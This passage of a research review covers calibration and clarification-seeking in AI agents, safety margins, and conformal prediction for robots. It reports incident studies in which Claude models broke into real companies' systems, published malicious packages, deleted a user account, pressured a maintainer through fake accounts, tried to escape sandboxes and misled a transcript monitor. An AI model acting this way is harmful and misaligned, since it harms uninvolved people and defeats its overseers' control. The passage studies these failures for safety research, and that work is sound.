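*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance that the result was correct. The second copy could read files but not run code. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished change. In a last variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs first. The table shows approximate averages.

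| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

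Both before and after each task, every model's estimates put its success rate at least twice as high as it really was. The estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. In random pairs of one success and one failure, GPT's estimate after the task was higher for the success 58 percent of the time, Claude's 55 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, where chance would give 50. Estimates made before the task did slightly better, at 62, 64 and 53 percent, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

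A finished change may look so convincing that the model no longer accounts for the original difficulty. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model first estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the exact name of an option was hard to know without outside documentation. It raised its estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible change, but the change failed.

The agents' confidence fell during the work about equally on tasks that would succeed and tasks that would fail, so their apparent growth in caution did little to distinguish the two. Average confidence on the two groups stayed within 5 points. Claude's confidence dropped more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception. From halfway onwards, it gave a success higher confidence than a failure 64 percent of the time.

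Looking for bugs lowered every model's estimates. GPT's fell by about 12 points for good and bad changes alike, so subtracting a constant would have had the same benefit. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for bad changes than for good ones. The gap between Claude's average estimates for good and bad changes widened from 5 to 12 points. Gemini's average estimate for bad changes went from 2 points above its average for good changes to 10 points below. These improvements could be due to chance, and looking for bugs raised the cost of an estimate from 23 to 52 cents per task.

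For a safety margin, failing to tell good work from bad is a worse fault than overconfidence. A developer can correct estimates that are always too high. But if an agent reports about 73 percent confidence whether it succeeds or fails, the corrected estimate is about 35 percent for every task, and a person should review either all of the work or none of it. Similarly, the tabletop robot that can't tell a clean lens from a dirty one has to keep the same margin for both.

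### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

Even an agent that recognises a problem may not act on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the same questions, even those that requested clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time.

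Part of this gap comes from the test. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so their recognition was less accurate than it looks. The instruction to answer also gave them a reason not to ask. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and including Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

More worryingly, when Su and Cardie added relevant passages from Wikipedia, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55 percent, but the models asked even less. The passages made it easier to give an answer but couldn't show which film the user had in mind, just as a sharp camera image of an empty road doesn't show what is behind a parked van.

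In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in agents that answer questions by researching them on the web in several steps. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points at which several candidates fit the description or the question contains a mistake. At each point the agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who supplies a clue. The best model answered 43 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 percent when the questions were clear.

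Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4 percent of the ambiguous points, compared with 56.5 percent for those that guessed directly and 51.9 percent for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so they may have searched more at the harder points, and real users wouldn't always have a clue ready. Still, the repeated searching suggests that the agents that searched repeatedly before guessing had found several candidates and picked one without asking.

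Warning the agents about ambiguity helped them detect it more than it helped them complete tasks correctly. Their average score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45 to 65 percent, but final accuracy rose only from 29 to 34 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the warning but did no better. An agent can also ask good questions without asking many. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95 percent of them were on target.

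One remedy is to have a separate agent look for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, using one agent to find the gaps and another to write the code. The pair, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 69.4 percent of tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent, and asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones. However, *CONTRA* (2026) found that this method often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA*'s own method first lists many possible questions, then discards those whose answers wouldn't change the program's behaviour.

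### Needless questions

An agent that asked about everything would pass most of these tests, yet many questions aren't worth asking. Suppose a user looking for a flat hasn't said whether a short commute matters more than a balcony. If the same flat is best either way, the agent should book a viewing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into an exact rule. Let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions if the user's preferences are p. The agent should act whenever

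∩ Γ(p) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers every p that fits what the user has said. In words, at least one action must be acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be. If there is none, the agent should ask. If no action meets the user's requirements at all, a question about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest change to the requirements. The first case resembles the robot that has to stop on a painted line, where noise doesn't change the best aim.

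The study used 4,320 tasks in matched pairs, so that exactly half called for acting and the other half called for a question or a proposed change. GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14 percent on those tasks and less than 1 percent on the others. Claude 5 Sonnet's error rates were 22 and 4 percent.

These models err in the opposite direction from those of Su and Cardie. They are newer, but the setting also differs, because here a question was one of the listed responses and the missing preference was easy to see. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. On another 540 matched pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right 77 percent of the time, and 98 percent once the prompt specified what each kind of answer had to contain. Much of the apparent excess of caution therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions.

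Needless questions also make the necessary ones less effective. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see (cited in Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). Someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests, and then an extra question adds little safety.

### How often a coding agent asks in real use

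Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But a complex task also contains more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them would ask more often even if it had no sense of its own uncertainty. Claude's reasons for stopping also fit this explanation. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent), followed by clarifying a vague request (13 percent) and seeking approval before an action (11 percent).

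The data also don't show whether the questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the result. Claude itself judged how complex each task was. A stronger test would check whether the agent asked more often before work that turned out wrong than before work that turned out right.

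### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models rarely admit doubt. Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper score answers only as right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a change to a program passes its tests. Developers who train models to do well on such benchmarks will reward guessing, much as the scoring in the noisy maze rewarded the robot for driving on.

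A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then earns

p·1 − (1 − p)·k

on average. This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so answering pays only when

p > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
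| 99 | 99% |

A tester who wants a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t can set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can adapt to it and testers can check whether its error rate falls as the threshold rises.

The same reasoning covers an agent that can ask. If a question costs q points and the reply guarantees success, asking earns 1 − q. Acting without asking is better only when p − (1 − p)k > 1 − q, which simplifies to

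p > 1 − q/(1 + k)

If asking a question forfeits a tenth of the point for a correct answer (q = 0.1) and errors carry no penalty, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. If an error loses 9 points, it should ask whenever it is less than 99 percent sure. But in a test where nobody replies, a question forfeits the whole point (q = 1). With no penalty for errors, the threshold then drops to zero, so training an agent only in such conditions does not reward it for learning to ask.

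A penalty for wrong submissions helps only if the agent estimates its chance of success accurately. After doing the work, GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance of success at 73 percent, but its actual success rate was 35 percent. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, the agent should submit only when its chance of success is above 50 percent. An agent that trusted the 73 percent estimate and submitted everything would average 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 points per task, compared with 0 for submitting nothing.

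The argument shows that scoring rewards guessing, but not that scoring caused models to guess. Kalai and colleagues also exclude ambiguous requests from their definition of an error. But a test that accepts only one reading of a vague request, and gives no credit for asking for clarification, rewards guessing in the same way.

### Whether higher stakes lead to more questions

According to the formula, an agent should need more confidence before taking an action that could do more harm. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a service. For each job, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through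 a shared system. Most of the robot studies lacked this kind of margin-response test.

The agents asked more questions and acted less often as the target became more ambiguous, but they changed their behavior far too little. They acted in about 71 percent of runs when the instruction named the target exactly and in about 60 percent when it was most ambiguous. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that touched something other than the intended target rose from 10 to 75 percent.

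The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). Some of the instructions were clear enough to act on in either case, which would hide part of any effect of the stakes. But about 37 percent of the actions in each condition hit a wrong target, so the agents had many opportunities to be more cautious.

The agents also did not ask most often when the instruction was vaguest. Across four levels, from the clearest intended action to the least clear, Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30, 34, 63 and 50 percent of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has something definite to ask about when a target is missing, but not when the aim is vague or the setting is risky.

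How often a model asked also depended on the software running it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 percent of runs in Codex, its maker's own program, and in 11 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2 percent of runs. The agents ran commands without human approval, and most of the models were small or cheap, so larger models might respond more to the stakes.

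### Training agents to admit doubt

If scoring encourages guessing, changing the reward should discourage it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected score only when the probability of being correct exceeds r. A moderate r significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

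Other researchers penalise wrong answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. A fixed penalty sets a fixed threshold, so a model trained to answer trivia at 50 percent confidence would apply the same standard to a question about drug doses. The paper's method, RLEC, trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets. It largely preserved the model's general abilities, and its calibration was competitive with other methods.

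Some methods reward agents for asking good questions, because "I don't know" is a poor response when the user could supply the missing fact. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards an agent for questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about incomplete programming requests. A prompt rule like Matsnev's requires the agent to ask a question when its stated doubt reaches a set level, but this depends on the stated doubt being accurate.

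### Results on the newest models

Recent models ask good questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. Separately, it answers questions about what the client wanted.

| Model | Understood the requirements | Delivered working software |
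|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |

The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these scores don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The gap between the columns also doesn't prove that the agents program poorly, because a task counts as delivered only if it passes every test, and one misunderstood requirement can make it fail.

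Asking doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so the agent can find out only by checking the records.

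In 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, 56 percent of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52 percent from the project itself.

The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the user's instruction was incomplete but the agent could discover every missing requirement by reading files or running experiments. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when given the full requirements, with GPT-5.6 Sol dropping the least. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence and inspect the project raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points over following the instruction literally, but they still fell well short. In most failures, the agents could do the work but used the evidence badly. Some fixed the case the user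 had reported but missed the rule behind it. Others never opened the record that would have shown what was required, or printed the decisive evidence in their own test runs and then didn't use it.

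## Whether doubt changes what language model agents do

Agents can also disregard evidence that an action will harm someone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

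- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system.
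- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. When the command for ending it failed, the model broke into a third party's machine.

The uncertain fact in these runs was whether a system belonged to the exercise. The rule for when a guess is worth its penalty applies here too. If finishing a simulated exercise earns 1 point, breaking into a real company loses L points, stopping earns nothing, and the target is real with probability p, continuing is worthwhile only when

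L < (1 − p)/p

If an agent sees a 5 percent chance that its target is real, continuing is justified only if a real break-in would be less than 19 times as bad as an unfinished exercise. A real break-in is surely worse than that, so an agent with an appropriate margin would stop or check long before it was certain that the target was real.

In one follow-up test, the researchers paused a copy of a Mythos 5 run and asked the model for this probability, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent and added that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not the harmful one. Even at 1 percent, continuing made sense only if a real attack was less than 99 times as bad as an unfinished exercise. Across all cases where the model said there was some chance of harm, it took that back 56 percent of the time when challenged,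 and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time.

### Replaying a run with different evidence

The researchers used resampling to find out what the models were responding to. They cut off a recorded run just before an important decision, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another model simulated replies from the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. A language model grader then counted how often the model took the action in question. This is a margin-response test with the strength of the evidence in place of σ.

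Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had treated only about 1 percent of the results as signs of the real internet. It attributed 72 percent to a simulation and didn't raise the question for the other 27 percent. The copies were asked to decide and the original was not, which may explain why the original didn't always raise the question, but doesn't explain why it attributed most of the results to a simulation.

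The reasoning also became more one-sided as the run went on. When copies of Mythos 5 were paused shortly after it settled on its plan, they acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real at the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, for example by adding details of genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test's boundaries stayed near 45 percent. In replays from an earlier point, before any harmful action, the model went outside the boundaries 74 to 89 percent of the time, again with no clear effect from the evidence.

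The jump to 88 percent probably overstates how much the model's assessment changed, because the figure counts any hedged mention of the possibility, and a model may mention a doubt it considers small. When the researchers asked the model at the end of each replay whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging this possibility rose only from 10 to 17 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

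The researchers also tried a single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, Mythos 5 did not upload the package by the original route in any replay, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The model therefore changed its behavior when it was nearly certain that the machine was live, but hardly at all when it was in doubt.

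Reminders worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took after it.

| Turns since the reminder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays that stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

The reminder was still in the model's input after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the reminder's effect weakened through a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. This resembles the copycat problem in imitation learning, where a policy repeats the driver's recent actions. The intervening turns presumably came from the original recording. If so, the input also included turns in which the model apparently ignored the reminder, which may have weakened its effect further.

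It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

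The one-sided reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about half when the written reasoning was removed.

### Adding evidence one piece at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

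*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this run for the most direct measurement of the margin response so far. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 simulated turns or asked it about the situation.

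With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Attacks fell to three in 25 runs only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. The size of the gap depends on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

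Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs. A model that answers correctly when asked about harm can still leave it out of its reasoning while working on a task.

### An irreversible step on an unchecked assumption

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the website was reachable. It deleted a user's account on that assumption. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time.

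The model's answers to direct questions didn't justify the assumption. When the researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25 percent that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. By the rule above, continuing would make sense only if harming an unrelated company was less than three times as bad as leaving the exercise unfinished. When they asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. But when they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that the authorisation did not. Checking this before acting would have prevented the deletion.

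Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 changed its actions in response to evidence, but only when the evidence was about permission. The table shows how often it acted on the real company's system in replays.

| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
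| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record made little difference because the model already believed that the company was real. The notice reduced the more dangerous actions about tenfold and reading by a little more than half. That is roughly the right pattern, since reading something by mistake does less damage than deleting it. But an agent that holds back only when a notice forbids access has no safety margin on systems without one.

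This is a single case from an unusual test, one that asks for a break-in. But the habit is probably more general, since the agents Ji and colleagues tested on routine software jobs also took little account of how much harm a mistake could do.

### Whether the agent has a way to stop

The internal research model considered its situation much more carefully. After losing its target, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it could reach was real, but still wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. During that period it judged 31 percent of the evidence to be real, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone judged 66 percent to be real. In three-quarters of replays, the model concluded that the internet was simulated.

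Later the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped, which looked like a proper response to new evidence. When Anthropic replayed the moment, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

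The response depended on the evidence, since it disappeared when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. The model stopped every time only when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

Allowing the model to give up also had a large effect. The researchers added an instruction saying it could end a task that had become impossible, with a valid reason and without penalty. When they replayed the run from the moment the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the later point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 percent of the time.

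In the original test, stopping counted as failure, much as the robot in the noisy maze lost as many points for standing still as for crashing. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times in all and couldn't, so the lack of that option partly explains its behavior. But it also never questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it attacked.

### Newer models in simulated versions

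Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models in them. In one, a model could solve a security exercise only by going outside the exercise's stated scope. In another, a model could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
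|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both columns. But in the security exercise, shown in the first column, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so that column shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more than it shows steady progress. The second column shows a clearer improvement, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

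It is hard to estimate from these rates how often models would behave this way in real use. An automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If the environment showed clear signs of being a simulation, attacking it was less reckless than it looks.

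Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more careful than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three slightly older models. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

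### A faulty test or a faulty model

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed over the summer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had given the models false information, the task was to attack something, and such tests normally include realistic details. On this view, the models acted reasonably on a false belief, and the remedy is better isolation and clearer instructions. In July, Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

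By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models. The September assessment identified the models' faults as biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task). Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

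Several points support the July reading. The false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to expect a simulation. Some errors came from outdated knowledge, since Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the systems were staged. Security tests may also encourage the behaviour, because they favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles. A fresh reminder of scope stopped Mythos 5 nine times out of ten, so a better prompt would probably have prevented some of the harm.

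But a false belief explains the attacks only if correcting it changes what the model does. Correction did change what Opus 4.7 did, once it concerned permission. Evidence short of an outright statement changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. The AISI result is even harder to explain by a false belief, because the model attacked in every run under conditions in which it would usually say, if asked, that the victim was real.

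The percentages should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers chose these runs because they had gone wrong, and the replays began partway through, with the model's earlier misconduct already in its input. Language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every judgement by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, and identifying a margin response depends on those comparisons.

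METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based solely on that August report, so it can't settle the question.

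### What training rewarded

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it suggests that training may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Many training tasks take place in simulated websites and programs, where the model's actions cannot harm real third parties. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Unless the reward penalises such acts even in simulation, training does not teach a policy to distinguish real victims from simulated ones, just as training only on dry roads does not teach a driving policy to slow down on snow.

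Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks that had been made impossible, and it was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic chose to release it. The company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

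In a later experiment, the researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5, taken from midway through its training, on a wider range of such tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released model's median score was 4.

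## Setting the margin after training

A developer can measure how large a trained system's errors tend to be and set a safety margin based on that, without retraining the system to be more careful. Committees that write structural design codes do much the same with partial factors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a margin with a known failure rate. For example, the tabletop robot might be allowed to fall on at most 10 percent of stops.

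1. The developer holds out some cases that played no part in training. Here the robot estimates its distance from the edge 19 times, and someone measures the true distances.
2. Each case gets an error score. The score here is how much further away the edge seemed than it was, because only errors in that direction cause falls.
3. The developer sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated failure rate. This is position 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two largest scores are 1.3 and 1.8 cm, the 18th is 1.3 cm.
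4. On new stops, the robot aims 1.3 cm short of the estimated edge.

The guarantee holds because, if the new stop is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the 18th score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 10 percent. The argument works for any distribution of errors and any network.

However, guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. With N cases, the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or 5 percent here. To guarantee the 0.027 percent of the earlier tabletop example, the developer would need at least 3,703 held-out stops. The Eurocode target of β = 3.8 would require nearly 14,000. Writers of structural codes need less data because they assume a distribution and extrapolate from it.

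Conformal prediction instead assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration. If σ was 1 cm during calibration but a dirty lens later raises it to 4 cm, a robot with a 1.3 cm margin falls on about 37 percent of stops.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the lens is dirty on half of all stops, both in calibration and in use, the method sets a margin of about 3.4 cm. The robot then falls on 10 percent of stops overall, but on 20 percent of those with a dirty lens and almost none of the others. If the robot can estimate σ, the developer can improve on this by dividing each error by σ before ranking. The margin then becomes a fixed multiple of σ, about 1.3 cm with a clean lens and 5.1 cm with a dirty one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead calculates a separate error bound for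 each region that the system passes through.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In its method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability. People label the correct option in 400 held-out cases, and the error score for each case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is a quantile of these scores. It acts if one option remains and asks if there are several.

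For example, suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If q is 0.8, the cutoff is 20 percent. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55 percent and the metal bowl 35 percent, the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 85 and 10 percent, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

In a real kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87 percent of trials and asked for help in 67 percent. A simpler rule, which added up the model's raw probabilities, needed help in 81 percent of trials to choose correctly as often. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62 percent of trials. But the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks with KnowNo, because the guarantee covers only the choice of step. The guarantee holds only if the robot has identified the objects correctly, can carry out the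 step, and gets a correct answer from the person.

When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards the last options on the list, requests for help rose to 86 percent, but the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent. A safety margin should respond this way to a less reliable system.

Tasks with several steps are harder because each action affects what the robot encounters next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. In a sorting task with a 75 percent target, the robot planned correctly in 76 percent of trials but asked for help at least once in 92 percent.

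Later work has extended the method. *CovNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that search for objects. It reports that Ren and colleagues also used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should explore further before answering a question. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions.

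### Barriers that allow for perception error

A control barrier function sets a limit on how fast a machine may approach danger. It expresses safety as a number that must not fall below zero, such as the distance d to an edge. A filter then changes each command as little as possible to keep that number from falling too fast. For a robot driving at speed v towards the edge, the rule could be

v ≤ k·d

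With k = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 10 cm a second when it is 10 cm from the edge and at 1 cm a second when it is 1 cm away, so it never reaches the edge.

This rule needs the true distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten it to allow for perception error. If the robot's estimate d̂ is never wrong by more than E, the rule becomes

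v ≤ k·(d̂ − E)

With E = 4 cm, the robot stops where the edge appears 4 cm away. In more complicated machines, the filter may also have to subtract a term that grows with the strength of the command, because an error in the estimated state can make the command's effect uncertain.

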